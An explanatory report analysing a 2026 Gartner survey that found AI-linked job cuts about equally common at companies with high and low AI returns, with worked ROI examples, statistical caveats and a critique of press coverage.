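# The Gartner survey on AI-linked job cuts and financial returns

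## Job cuts, AI spending and return on investment: the basic terms

In May, the advisory firm Gartner (2026) reported on a survey of large companies that were piloting or deploying AI agents or related automation. About 80% of them had reduced their workforce. Companies with good returns on the technology had cut jobs about as often as those with modest or negative returns.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. It might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and close the case. A workforce reduction is any fall in the number of staff, including through layoffs or by not replacing people who resign. Return on investment, or ROI, compares what a project brings in with what it costs.

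Many people would have guessed a different result. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the survey, said one would expect the companies with the most ROI to be able to cut the most jobs (*AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense*, in the trade publication CIO.com, 2026).

### Why executives look to the payroll

If software lets eight people do the work of ten, a company can keep its output and pay two fewer salaries. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, described this reasoning among managers of US public companies. Ma and colleagues had studied those companies' AI investments and layoff announcements over five years. Managers who have spent heavily on AI face pressure to show a strong return, and cutting staff can produce one quickly. Payroll savings are also easy to measure. Better products and faster service take longer to affect sales,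 and a finance department will struggle to prove that AI caused the improvement.

Much of the pressure comes from boards. Nate Suda, another Gartner analyst, wrote in Computer Weekly's *Gartner: How CIOs can lead the talent remix* that directors read about layoffs at technology firms and ask their own executives, "Where are our savings?" Gartner's *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing* says that boards require many leaders to cut headcount. HRD's *CEOs wary of losing work due to failed AI adoption, report finds* covered a survey by the software company Dataiku in which 62% of chief executives said their board was pressing them for measurable results from AI. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, published by the World Economic Forum (2026), half of the chief executives believed their job stability depended on getting AI right in 2026.

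The advisory firm Teneo found that over half of investors expected new AI projects to pay off within six months, while only 16% of chief executives at the largest companies thought that achievable. Dataiku sells AI software, and BCG and Teneo sell advice, so all three have some interest in promoting a sense of urgency. Still, their surveys are consistent with what Ma and Suda describe.

Companies can also look for gains from AI outside payroll. In a Goldman Sachs survey that Fortune (2025) reported, 47% of bankers said their clients used AI mostly to raise productivity and revenue, and only about a fifth said mostly to cut costs. In its headcount guidance, Gartner suggests preventing fraud, negotiating better terms with suppliers and forecasting cash flow more accurately, which can save money without layoffs.

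Saving time also does not necessarily save money. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* reports that teams save about five hours per person per week with AI, but that most of this time goes to low-value tasks. In a 40-hour week, eight employees who each save five hours free up the equivalent of one full-time job, but to cut that job, the employer has to reorganize the work so that seven people can do it.

Suda wrote in 2025 that removing roles takes a productivity gain of roughly 30% to 65% across a whole function, and that customer service, one of the most successful uses of AI, had reached 14% to 34%. A 10% gain for one team member often improved the whole process by only 1%, because the work then waited for somebody else. AI systems have improved since then, so the gap may be narrower now.

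### What ROI measures, and what people confuse with it

The formula is short:

ROI = (gain from the project − cost of the project) ÷ cost of the project

A company that spends $10 million on a project and gains $12 million from it has an ROI of 20%. A project that gains what it cost has an ROI of zero, and one that gains nothing has an ROI of −100%. The person using the formula has to choose the period and decide which costs belong to the project. The formula counts a dollar that arrives in three years the same as a dollar that arrives today. It also assumes that the project caused the gain, which is usually the hard part to show for AI.

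News coverage tends to confuse ROI with other kinds of financial gain. The headline of Fortune's *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) described layoffs driven by automation as "failing to generate returns". Gartner's finding concerned the ROI that executives reported from their autonomous technologies, but a reader could mistake it for a finding that the layoffs saved no money, that profits fell or that shareholders lost out.

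Money freed in a budget is the simplest of the four quantities. If a department's payroll falls by $5 million, its head has $5 million to spend on something else. Poitevin was referring to this money in Gartner's announcement: "Workforce reductions may create budget room, but they do not create return." HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, makes a similar distinction for public bodies. *The Government Efficiency Framework* (2025) calls the fall in running costs the gross efficiency, and subtracts the costs of delivering it to get the net efficiency. In one example, a department replaces an IT system to employ fewer people. The saving is the fall in staff costs minus the price of the new system and the cost of running it. If the department employs fewer people because it intends to do less, the framework doesn't count the money as an efficiency.

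The ROI formula for an AI project includes only the AI spending and the gains that the AI produced. Company profit is all revenue minus all costs, whether or not they relate to AI. A layoff can therefore raise profit for a year while the AI project earns nothing. Poitevin accepted in the CIO.com article that layoffs may bring short-term profit gains.

Shareholders' return is the change in the share price plus any dividends. Share prices depend on what investors expect, so they can jump on the day a company announces a layoff, months before it has saved any money. Researchers disagree about whether this usually happens. *Forget Layoffs* asserts that the stock market rewards companies for announcing AI-enabled layoffs. Ma and colleagues measured the reactions and found an average close to zero, with exceptions such as the payments company Block, whose shares rose.

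### Replacement, hiring restraint and repositioning

An AI-linked job cut is any workforce reduction that a company or researcher connects with AI, whether or not AI caused it. Gartner's analysts sort these cuts into three kinds, which they call reduce, restrain and reposition. This report uses the plainer names replacement, hiring restraint and repositioning.

Replacement means that AI does work employees used to do, or enough of it that fewer employees can finish the rest. Suda's example is a contact centre where an AI tool guides new staff through difficult calls, so that beginners perform like veterans. If the centre then handles the same calls with fewer people, the AI has reduced its payroll. Replacement accounted for only around 1% of 2025 layoffs in Gartner's counts, but it is what most people picture when they hear of an "AI layoff".

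Hiring restraint means leaving vacancies unfilled because existing staff can handle the work with the help of AI. According to Suda, this happens when a senior engineer or consultant finds it quicker to do a new task with an AI assistant than to teach a junior colleague, so the company sees less need for juniors. Nobody loses a job, and the payroll doesn't fall. The company avoids a future cost, which has some value, but it has no more cash than before.

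In an example from HM Treasury's framework, ten employees handle 100 customer queries an hour, and a new IT system raises that to 150. If demand stays at 100, seven people could do the work, but the department would save money only if it removed three posts. If demand grows to 150, the department avoids hiring the five more people it would have needed at the old rate, but its budget is no smaller. The framework classes this kind of gain as "non-cash releasing". The College of Policing's *Appendix: Benefit types* (2026), which sets out similar categories for British police forces, puts cost avoidance under the same heading.

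The avoided cost can also be provisional. Suda said in CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about ‘repositioning’ than ‘replacement’* that some companies keep the money for a job in the budget, delay hiring and reconsider every month.

Repositioning moves money from older business lines to AI. In Supply Chain Management Review's *Surging AI adoption doesn't match mass layoff narrative*, Thomas O'Connor of Gartner named Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Block as companies doing this. According to Suda, Salesforce laid off 1,000 employees while creating 2,000 sales jobs to sell its AI products. Such layoffs free up money for AI, but the salary savings don't count as a return on AI because it didn't do the work of the people who left. Repositioning may still be a very good decision, but the gain would have to come later, from customers who buy the new products.

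So replacement is the only one of the three in which AI directly lowers what a company already spends on staff, but it isn't necessarily the most profitable. A growing company that holds its headcount steady for five years could easily gain more than one that lays off a few hundred people.

Cuts made before AI can do the work don't fit this scheme well. In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) reported from a survey of executives that companies were cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do. Such a company may call its cut replacement, but until the AI can do the work, the saving comes from employing fewer people, and either the remaining staff take on the extra work or it doesn't get done.

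### An invented example

The firm in this example and all its figures are invented. It cuts 1,000 jobs that each cost $100,000 a year in pay and benefits, which saves $100 million a year. It pays $40 million in one-time severance and spends $60 million a year on the AI that takes over the work. All the workers leave on the first day of the first year. The cost per job is realistic for the United States, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) gives an average of $46.89 per hour worked in private industry in June 2026, or about $97,500 over 2,080 hours.

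| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 with 300 rehired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll saving | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| Pay of rehired staff | none | none | −$36m |
| Severance | −$40m | none | none |
| AI spending | −$60m | −$60m | −$60m |
| Net gain | $0 | $40m | $4m |
| ROI | 0% | 67% | about 7% |

In the first year the firm gains $100 million and spends $100 million, so the net gain is zero. In the second year it pays no severance, so it gains $100 million for $60 million of AI spending, a return of (100 − 60) ÷ 60, or 67%. At the end of the first year its managers could truthfully announce annual payroll savings of $100 million, although the project had produced no net gain. An investor who wanted a return within six months would have been disappointed, because by then the firm had saved $50 million and spent $70 million.

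Suppose the AI can't do all of the work, and the firm has to rehire 300 people at $120,000 each at the start of the second year. Their salaries cost $36 million, which reduces the gain to $64 million. The return is then (64 − 60) ÷ 60, or about 7%. An accountant who treated the new salaries as a project cost, instead of a smaller gain, would get 4%. If the firm rehired 334 people, it would lose money on the project that year.

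In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies will need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off and replaced with AI, often at a significantly higher cost. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its forecast is of little use for judging any particular company.

The example leaves out the cost of redesigning work processes, which a real firm would probably face. Suda put this at one to three times the cost of installing the AI. If $20 million of the first year's AI spending went on installation, redesign would add $20 million to $60 million, and the first year would end in a loss. The example also assumes that the remaining staff work as well as before. Ma and colleagues found that employees' comments about AI became much more negative after their company announced AI layoffs. They also found that companies with more negative comments tended to be less productive, though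 this correlation doesn't show which causes which.

Job cuts can bring high returns when AI does the work of the people who leave. If the firm rehired nobody and its AI bill fell from $60 million to $40 million, its second-year ROI would be 150%. Even if the bill stayed at $60 million a year, five years without rehiring would bring in $500 million for $340 million of spending, an ROI of 47%.

All of these figures assume that the firm could not have cut the jobs without AI. Suppose instead that sales had fallen and the firm would have let the same 1,000 people go anyway. It would still save $100 million a year, but none of that would be a return on AI. The AI would have cost $60 million a year and saved nothing, so its ROI would be −100%. If AI led to only some of the cuts, its ROI depends on how many. At a saving of $100,000 per job, AI has to account for 600 of the 1,000 cuts to cover its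 annual cost.

Outsiders can rarely find that number, and companies have reasons to overstate it. In February 2026, in remarks that Angelo quoted, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing. Altman didn't know how common it was, and said that AI was also displacing some jobs.

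## What Gartner asked and what it found

Gartner surveyed 350 business executives around the world in the third quarter of 2025 and announced the results on 5 May 2026. Each executive's company had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and was piloting or had deployed at least one of AI agents, intelligent automation or "autonomous technologies". Gartner wanted to know how far large companies had got with what it calls autonomous business, in which both software and staff act more independently. The comparison between job cuts and returns, which made the news, was one of the survey's results.

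### A loose entry test

Gartner uses "autonomous business" as a broad term that includes AI agents, robotic process automation (software that follows fixed rules to move data between programs) and digital twins (computer models of real things such as factories). Gartner's *Autonomous Business Is Coming, Powered by AI* also lists "machine customers" and products that adapt themselves as components.

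"Intelligent automation" is a loose term too. It usually means robotic process automation combined with some machine learning, for example to read scanned invoices, and many companies had it years before AI agents were available. So the survey was probably open to companies that had invoice-reading software but no AI agents. It was probably also open to companies where only one team was trying out one agent, and where AI could hardly be the reason for cutting 10% of the workforce.

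It's also unclear what the executives understood by autonomous business, since Gartner hasn't published any definition it gave them. In November 2025, a few weeks after the fieldwork, Gartner (2025) described four ways people and AI might share work, and matched autonomous business to the one with "fewer to no workers". By May 2026 it was writing that autonomous business "does not mean humanless business".

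### Similar rates of job cuts at high and low returns

If all 350 executives answered the question, about 280 of them (80%) reported workforce reductions. Gartner described the reduction rates in the higher-ROI and lower-ROI groups only as "nearly equal", and its lower group combined executives who had modest gains with those who had negative outcomes.

Gartner didn't publish the two rates, but both must be close to 80% if they are nearly equal and the overall figure is 80%. So roughly four in five of the companies with high returns had cut jobs.

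The only figures for the size of the cuts come from interviews. *AI-driven layoffs aren’t making business sense* gives the average reduction as "between 1% and 15%". An average is normally a single number, so the range may be the answer most executives ticked, or the spread of averages across industries. Computerworld, another trade publication, reported in *AI-led job cuts don’t always mean stronger ROI* (2026) that some companies had cut up to 20%.

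Helen Poitevin of Gartner told Angelo that the cuts looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". "Small" fits the bottom of the range better than the top, since few people would call a 15% cut small. The survey can't show that the cuts were a one-time exercise, because Gartner asked these executives only once. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a newer Gartner survey in which 54% of businesses planned to fund AI through cost-cutting and reductions in sales and administrative staff.

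Gartner's own guidance puts the headcount reductions AI can support at 0% to 3% where employees do the same work with an AI assistant. Where a company redesigns a whole process, reductions typically reach up to 10%, and in a few highly automated contact centres up to 50%. Gartner also says that cutting headcount because AI has raised the skills of junior staff is "not yet used at scale". If this guidance is right, then at most of the companies in the 80%, AI was not doing the work of the people who left. This fits Gartner's counts of announced layoffs, which attribute very few of them to AI productivity.

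### Poitevin's explanations

Poitevin gave the press two reasons why job cuts and returns might not go together, and they don't have the same implications.

In the Computerworld interview, Poitevin called labour reduction "not the best" measure of ROI and pointed to revenue, growth and time to market. Poitevin said companies that look only to the workforce "tend to be the 'laggards'" because they miss these other gains. This could be true even if companies with high and low returns cut jobs at equal rates. Both might cut 5% of their staff, but the company with high returns would also use AI to sell more or release products sooner. The cuts themselves would then make little difference to returns. Gartner has not published figures that separate companies that only cut jobs from those that also did other things, which it would need to support the point about laggards.

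The other reason concerns trust. In the CIO.com interview, Poitevin advised executives not to use AI as an excuse for layoffs "if you want to get AI value". Poitevin thinks employees are less afraid that AI could do their whole job than that their chief executive believes it could. The reasoning seems to be that frightened employees won't help make AI work. That is plausible, but if the effect were large, companies that cut jobs would probably have lower returns, and the survey found no such pattern. The damage may have been small, or the savings from the cuts may have offset it.

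Poitevin also made an exception for the IT industry, where most AI-linked layoffs were repositioning. Gartner hasn't reported how many of the 350 executives worked at technology companies, or whether the result changes without them.

### People amplification

Gartner's second claim is that companies improve their ROI by what it calls people amplification, meaning that they spend more on the skills, roles and working methods that let staff direct and extend AI systems. Poitevin described several practices that were more common among companies with high returns:

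- They trained employees to use AI, and taught some of them to build their own agents or automations.
- They created new roles for current employees, such as orchestrating AI agents, which means organizing the agents' work and checking that they do it properly.
- They set up "transition paths" into other work for people whose jobs AI would change.
- They took skill with AI into account when hiring staff and judging their performance.

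For instance, a claims handler at an insurance company might learn to build an agent that sorts incoming claims, and later move into a job supervising several such agents.

Gartner has published no figures for any of this. Computerworld reported only that companies with higher returns were "more likely" to do some of these things, which could mean 80% versus 40% or 55% versus 50%. Gartner also hasn't explained how it measured amplification. The higher returns could easily be a cause of these practices rather than a result, since a company needs people to orchestrate its agents only once it has agents that work, and good returns leave more money for training.

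Gartner contrasts companies that amplify people with companies that "eliminate the need for people", and its client report is titled *AI Layoffs Aren't Paying Off; People Amplification Is*. But about four in five of the companies with high returns had reduced their workforce, so if amplification was common among them, many must have done both. Gartner has not shown whether, for example, laying off 5% of staff and training the rest works better or worse than keeping and training everyone.

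The nearest public numbers come from a separate Gartner study of teams, summarized in *Forget Layoffs*. About one in three teams that used AI reported high productivity gains. Of those teams, 81% reported higher cost savings for the company than teams with lower gains, with an average difference of 27%. In the same group, 71% reported creating more novel products and 68% reported bigger improvements in quality. None of the gains led to a net reduction in headcount. Gartner recommends three practices from these teams: redesigning work around AI, sharing knowledge about it, and having managers coach staff to use it without fear.

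This is decent evidence that teams can benefit from AI without shrinking. It's weaker evidence for the claim about amplification, because the teams reported their own productivity rather than company ROI, and the published summary doesn't compare teams that received training with teams that lost staff.

Two executives backed Gartner's advice in the CIO.com article. Brian Behe, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity firm RIIG Technology, argued that companies that cut first and automated later had lost the institutional knowledge their AI needed. His argument seems strongest for work that depends on unwritten knowledge, such as how to handle a particular customer. Andy Williamson of ONLC Training recommended automating routine tasks so that employees have time to improve service or pursue new markets. Neither executive offered data, and Williamson's company sells IT training.

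Gartner returned to the claim in September 2026, arguing that workforce cuts deplete the supply of talent even if they bring short-term gains. In the same announcement, the analyst Tori Paulman predicted that executives would come to see their focus on automating work as their greatest mistake of the early AI era.

### The forecast of more jobs

In the May announcement, Gartner also predicted that autonomous business will create more jobs than it removes by 2028 to 2029. *AI Won't Cause a Jobs Apocalypse, but It Will Unleash Job Chaos* (Poitevin, Lovelock and colleagues, 2025) had included a forecast with the same dates six months earlier. In ITPro's *Gartner says AI won't create a 'jobs apocalypse'*, Poitevin attributed the expected upheaval to Gartner's modelling. IT Brief New Zealand called the prediction "the study's longer-term employment outlook", which could give the mistaken impression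 that it came from the 350 executives.

Gartner expects businesses to automate about 6 million roles worldwide between 2023 and 2029, according to Computerworld. That is 0.3% of roughly 2 billion jobs. Around 32 million jobs a year would change substantially. New demand for labour would appear in 2027 and 2028 and offset the cuts in 2029. It would come from existing occupations in which AI makes people more productive, new jobs managing AI systems, and new kinds of business, much as online shopping created work for delivery drivers. Gartner also expects ageing or shrinking populations to keep workers in demand, and customers to still want a person when the stakes are high.

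The dates imply that AI will remove at least as many jobs as it creates until about 2028. Gartner (2026) was more direct about the harm to workers in a later announcement for HR managers, in which the analyst Kaelyn Lowmaster said AI would "break down millions of careers" along the way. One reason is that companies are automating entry-level roles, so junior staff have fewer chances to build judgement.

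Two of Gartner's figures are hard to reconcile. At a conference in November 2025, Poitevin said that every day 150,000 jobs would evolve through upskilling and 70,000 more would need redesigning. Over a year that comes to about 80 million jobs, two and a half times the 32 million in the same announcement. The two figures may count different things, but Gartner didn't explain the difference.

Gartner made this forecast in 2025, and it depends heavily on what AI will be able to do in 2028. Gartner's standard disclaimer describes its publications as opinions that readers should not take as "statements of fact". The survey can't support the forecast, because Gartner asked about cuts that companies had already made.

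### What Gartner has not published

The full analysis is available only to Gartner's clients. The table sets out what the announcement and the interviews made public.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 350 executives at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Countries, industries and job titles |
| Technology | The three types that qualified a company | How many companies had each type, and how many had only a pilot |
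| Job cuts | About 80% of companies; average of 1% to 15%, up to 20% in some cases | The wording of the question, the period it covered, and the split between layoffs and unfilled vacancies |
| ROI | Two groups: "higher", and "modest gains or negative outcomes" | How executives calculated ROI, where one group ended and the other began, and how many were in each |
| Comparison | Rates "nearly equal" | The two rates and any test of statistical significance |
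| People amplification | A list of practices | How Gartner measured them, and how common they were in each group |

The grouping by ROI is probably the most important gap. A company that earned 5% on its AI spending and one that lost everything it spent would both belong in the lower group. Comparing such companies separately might have shown a difference in job cuts. Gartner may well have made this comparison, since Poitevin told CIO.com that rates were similar at companies with significant, modest and negative returns. But without the number of companies in each group, outsiders can't judge how meaningful that similarity is.

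Gartner also has a commercial interest in the message. It sells research and advice to executives, so it benefits if they keep investing in AI and believe that the investment requires new skills, roles and working methods. In its May announcement, Gartner referred readers to the report for clients and called itself "the World Authority on AI". Elsewhere it calls autonomous business a "strategic imperative" and warns companies of "displacement by early adopters". In the Gartner Business Quarterly for the second quarter of 2026, Poitevin and nine colleagues presented autonomous business as the way to make money from AI.

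Gartner states that it produces its research without influence from any third party. That addresses pressure from outsiders such as software vendors, but not Gartner's own interest in selling advice. This interest doesn't make the survey result wrong, and some of the executives reported negative returns, which does little to promote AI. Gartner's interest is a better reason for caution about people amplification, which it recommends and helps companies to do, but for which it has published no numbers.

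### How the press reported the survey

News outlets disagreed about whether AI had caused the job cuts. Gartner's headline referred to "AI layoffs", but its sentence about the 80% mentions only "workforce reductions" at companies that were using or testing the technology. Computerworld wrote that headcount had fallen "as a result of AI initiatives", but Hale inferred from the equal rates that AI agents weren't a key driver of the cuts (*'Workforce reductions may create budget room, but they do not create return'*, TechRadar). Angelo gave both readings in one paragraph of a Fortune article, writing that companies had reduced their workforce "irrespective of AI adoption" and that they had cut jobs "due to automation" whether or not it was generating returns.

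The published results don't show whether AI caused the job cuts. Every company in the survey was using or testing automation, so Gartner couldn't compare them with companies that weren't. Equal rates of job cuts at companies with high and low returns don't rule out AI as a cause either, because a company may cut jobs expecting returns from AI that it never gets.

Gartner grouped companies by ROI and looked at how many in each group had cut jobs. Several outlets reversed the comparison, grouping companies by job cuts and looking at their returns. Computerworld reported that companies that cut staff because of AI were doing no better than those that didn't. The National CIO Review's headline, *Companies Cutting Staff for AI See No Clear Gains*, has a similar emphasis.

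If companies with high returns cut jobs at the same rate as the rest, then companies that cut jobs were as likely to have high returns as companies that didn't. Suppose that 150 of the 350 companies had high returns and that exactly 80% of each group cut jobs (the 150 is invented). Then 120 of the 280 companies that cut jobs had high returns, as did 30 of the 70 that didn't, which is 43% in both cases. The average ROI could still differ between companies that cut jobs and companies that didn't, and Gartner has published neither average.

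Some articles claimed more than the result supports. Fox News' headline, *AI layoffs may be backfiring on companies*, suggests that the cuts did harm, but equal rates would mean that companies with cuts were as likely as the others to have high returns. Angelo reported Poitevin as saying that the companies with high ROI "were not the same ones" as those with AI-related reductions, and gave the nearly equal rates in the next sentence. Both can be true only if most of the reductions at the high-ROI companies had nothing to do with AI. ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* described AI and other automation as "not delivering any ROI as yet", although one of Gartner's two groups had higher ROI. People Matters, a personnel management publication, wrote that the reductions had little bearing on "financial performance", which the survey results don't cover.

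Gartner's term "workforce reduction rates" most naturally means the share of companies that made any cut, which would count a company that cut 1% of its staff the same as one that cut 20%. CIO.com wrote that companies with high and low returns had laid off workers "at a similar pace", which sounds as if they had cut similar shares of their staff. Poitevin's remark that the companies with the most ROI weren't the ones that cut the most suggests that Gartner compared deep cuts with shallow ones, but Gartner has published no returns by size of cut.

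## What equal rates of job cuts can and cannot show

Gartner wrote in the headline of its announcement that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns", but in the text it wrote that workforce reductions "do not appear to translate" into ROI.

The headline is a causal claim that the companies that cut jobs would have earned just as much from AI if they had kept everyone. The survey found only that companies with high and low returns had cut jobs at nearly the same rate. We would expect this if cuts made no difference, but it could also happen if cuts raised or lowered returns.

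### How large an effect the survey could miss

This table uses an invented split of 140 companies with higher ROI and 210 without, and assumes that exactly 80% of each group cut jobs.

| | Cut jobs | Did not cut jobs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ROI | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Modest or negative ROI | 168 | 42 | 210 |
| All | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Share with higher ROI | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The companies that cut jobs did exactly as well as the rest. But a different 350 companies would have given somewhat different numbers. If the 350 were a simple random sample, meaning that every eligible company had the same chance of selection, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two success rates would be:

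1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 280 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 70) ≈ 0.128, or about 13 percentage points

The term 0.4 × 0.6 measures how much a yes-or-no result with a 40% chance varies from company to company. Larger groups average out more of that variation, so the formula divides by each group's size, 280 and 70. The factor of 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true difference in about 95% of samples.

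So among all eligible companies, those that cut jobs could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points less likely to 13 points more likely than the others to have higher ROI. A board would care a great deal if job cuts raised the chance of success from 40% to 50%, but a survey of this size would detect that improvement only about one time in three. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small group of 70 companies. To reduce the margin to 5 points with the same proportions, Gartner would have needed about 2,300 companies.

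"Nearly equal" rates of job cuts could also leave a difference in ROI between companies that cut jobs and those that didn't. If 108 of the 140 companies with higher ROI had cut jobs (77%), and 172 of the other 210 (82%), Gartner could fairly call those rates nearly equal. But then 39% of the companies that cut jobs would have higher ROI, compared with 46% of those that didn't.

The calculation assumes a random sample, which Gartner probably didn't have. Its announcement doesn't explain how it found the executives, whether it paid them or whether it weighted their answers. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a checklist from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lists all three among the details to disclose. For samples that aren't random, it allows a margin of error only with a detailed description of the statistical model behind it. In earlier guidance, AAPOR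 (2016) listed the simple-random-sample formula as one of four common approaches for such samples, so the calculation is a reasonable rough guide. But it accounts only for chance differences between samples. If executives whose layoffs had gone badly were less willing to take part, the results would be biased however many executives Gartner surveyed.

### What counts as a job cut

A yes-or-no measure also doesn't show how deep the cuts were. At a company with 20,000 employees, a 1% cut is 200 people. If a tenth of the staff leave every year anyway, the company could make that cut in about five weeks by not replacing them. A 15% cut is 3,000 people and would almost certainly require layoffs.

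Suppose that half of the 280 companies made shallow cuts and half made deep ones. If 70 of the 140 shallow cutters had higher ROI (50%) and 42 of the 140 deep cutters did (30%), the total would still be 112, and the table above would look the same. It would also look the same if the two rates were swapped.

The reason for the cuts also matters. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% said they had reduced headcount because of AI. The two surveys covered different groups, so the 20% and 80% figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap would make sense if many of the companies in the 80% had cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

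Those other cuts would dilute any effect of the AI-driven ones. Suppose that 70 of the 350 companies cut jobs because AI was doing the work, and that these cuts raised their chance of higher ROI from 40% to 60%. Another 210 companies cut jobs for other reasons, and their chance stayed at 40%. Of the 280 companies that cut jobs, 126 would have higher ROI, or 45%, compared with 40% of the companies without cuts. A 20-point benefit would look like a 5-point one, which is well within the margin of error. Among companies with higher ROI, 82% would have cut jobs, compared with 79% of the others.

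### Confounders and reverse causation

A confounder is a third factor that affects both job cuts and returns. One obvious candidate is the state of the business. A retailer with falling sales is more likely to lay people off, and it may also get less from AI because it has less money to install it properly. In this invented example, cutting jobs raises the chance of higher ROI by 10 points for every type of company:

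| | Cut jobs: share with higher ROI | Did not cut jobs: share with higher ROI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sales | 58 of 100 (58%) | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Weak sales | 54 of 180 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 112 of 280 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |

The benefit disappears from the bottom row because most of the companies that cut jobs are weak, while few of those that didn't are. Gartner would get the same result if the cuts had done nothing.

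A confounder can also hide harm from job cuts. Companies that use AI heavily may get better returns from it and also cut more jobs. Suppose that 60% of heavy users without cuts and 50% of those with cuts have higher ROI, while for light users the figures are 32% without cuts and 22% with them. If 180 of 200 heavy users and 100 of 150 light users cut jobs, the overall rate is again 40% both for companies with cuts and for those without.

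In a survey that pools banks with manufacturers, differences between industries could make the companies that cut jobs look more successful even if the cuts contributed nothing. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives at US companies near the end of 2025. Finance and high-skill services had the largest expected productivity gains from AI in 2026 and also most of the expected job losses.

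Company size may also matter. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that the technology companies with the most advanced use of AI had significantly more employees on average, while in other sectors headcount had little relation to AI use. A very large employer is more likely to have cut at least some jobs, and it may also have more money and data for AI.

Returns can also lead to cuts (reverse causation). A bank whose AI has already brought in more loan business may decide it needs fewer clerks. Another bank, whose AI project is losing money, may lay people off to show the board some savings. The first case links cuts to high returns and the second links them to low returns, so the two could cancel out if both are common.

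Ma reported that some of the companies in his research began laying off staff to free up capital before they invested in AI. In the newer Gartner survey that Woollacott covered, a quarter of businesses had found money for AI in headcount or consultancy savings, and only 4% in savings from AI they already used. Gartner's announcement doesn't give the order of job cuts and AI spending at the 350 companies.

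### Self-reported returns, measured early

To report an ROI, an executive needs to know what the AI cost and what it brought in. In a separate Gartner survey, roughly 11% of organizations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. In October, Gartner (2026) reported that 44% of chief executives struggle to show stakeholders financial returns from AI. Some costs are also easy to leave out. In June, Gartner (2026) warned about hidden workforce costs, including AI-related roles that pay up to three or four times the average worker's pay.

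Baslandze and colleagues checked executives' impressions of productivity against their other answers. They asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the employment change from the revenue change. This implied that revenue per employee rose 0.6% in 2025. When asked directly about output per worker, the same executives reported an average gain of around 2%. The researchers think revenue probably lags behind real improvements, though they acknowledge that optimism can also affect survey answers.

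If executives at all companies were equally optimistic, the comparison between companies with and without cuts could still be fair. Random mistakes would make a real difference look smaller. If one executive in five accidentally put their company in the wrong ROI group, a true gap of 10 points would look like 6.

Mistakes in reported returns are worse if they depend on the job cuts. An executive who has just laid off 500 people may count the savings on their salaries as a return on AI, even if the AI did none of their work, while an executive who kept everyone has no such savings to count. This would make job cuts look better than they were.

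The timing of the survey can affect the result in either direction. The invented firm in the first section had an ROI of 0% in its first year, when it paid severance, and 67% in its second. Its executives would probably have been in Gartner's lower group if surveyed after 12 months, and in the higher group a year later. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar lag. The gains executives perceived in 2025 closely matched those that their revenue and staffing forecasts implied for 2026.

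Some costs of job cuts also appear later. Poitevin noted in *AI-led job cuts don't always mean stronger ROI* that some organizations had to rehire soon after cutting staff, and Gartner (2026) expects more rehiring by 2029. A company that cut jobs in June 2025 and answered the survey in August would not have reported the full savings or losses from those cuts.

### The same tests for people amplification

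Gartner takes the lack of correlation between job cuts and ROI as evidence that cuts don't work. It also takes the correlation between training and ROI as evidence that training works, an inference with the same weaknesses.

With groups of 140 and 210 companies, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points in the share using a practice, so a gap of 5 points would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

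Reverse causation, in which good returns pay for the training, is at least as plausible here as for job cuts. Good management is a likely confounder, since competent managers may both choose better AI projects and train people better. An executive who championed a training programme may also describe both the programme and the ROI too favourably.

The survey by Baslandze and colleagues is some evidence against Gartner's ranking. They compared productivity growth across about 360 companies according to their reasons for investing in AI. Companies that rated product development as very important had implied growth about 0.8 points higher in 2025 than companies that didn't, and the advantage was similar for those that rated reaching and serving customers as very important. Neither reducing labour costs nor developing the workforce was clearly associated with growth, although cost-cutting mattered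 somewhat more at larger companies, which are closer to the ones Gartner surveyed. These are correlations too, and training may take longer than a year to affect revenue.

Gartner's published results don't establish that a company would do better to spend a million dollars on training than on severance. Training may well be a good investment, though, and *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) found that it can support the productivity gains from AI among European firms.

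### The age of the fieldwork

The executives answered the survey between July and September 2025, and AI agents are much more capable now. In 2025, many companies that wanted to replace staff with AI had to cut jobs before the AI could do the work. If a company makes the same cut today, the AI is more likely to be able to do the work, so the returns on replacement may be higher. Poitevin expected the companies with the best returns to cut the most jobs, and that pattern could also have appeared since then.

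The companies have also changed since the survey. Gartner forecasts that spending on AI agent software will reach $206.5 billion in 2026, up from $86.4 billion in 2025. Many firms that had only a pilot when they answered have probably deployed agents by now, and so spend more on them and have more to gain.

However, better AI hasn't made returns easy to get. In a much newer Gartner report, just 3% of organizations said they had hit productivity and savings goals (Moore, 2026). That figure doesn't compare companies that cut jobs with companies that didn't, so it can't confirm or overturn the 2025 finding. The 2025 finding is best read as a description of large companies at an early stage of using agents.

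### The strongest claim the data supports

Among 350 large companies using or testing automation in the third quarter of 2025, those whose executives reported higher ROI were about as likely to have reduced their workforce as those whose executives reported modest or negative ROI.

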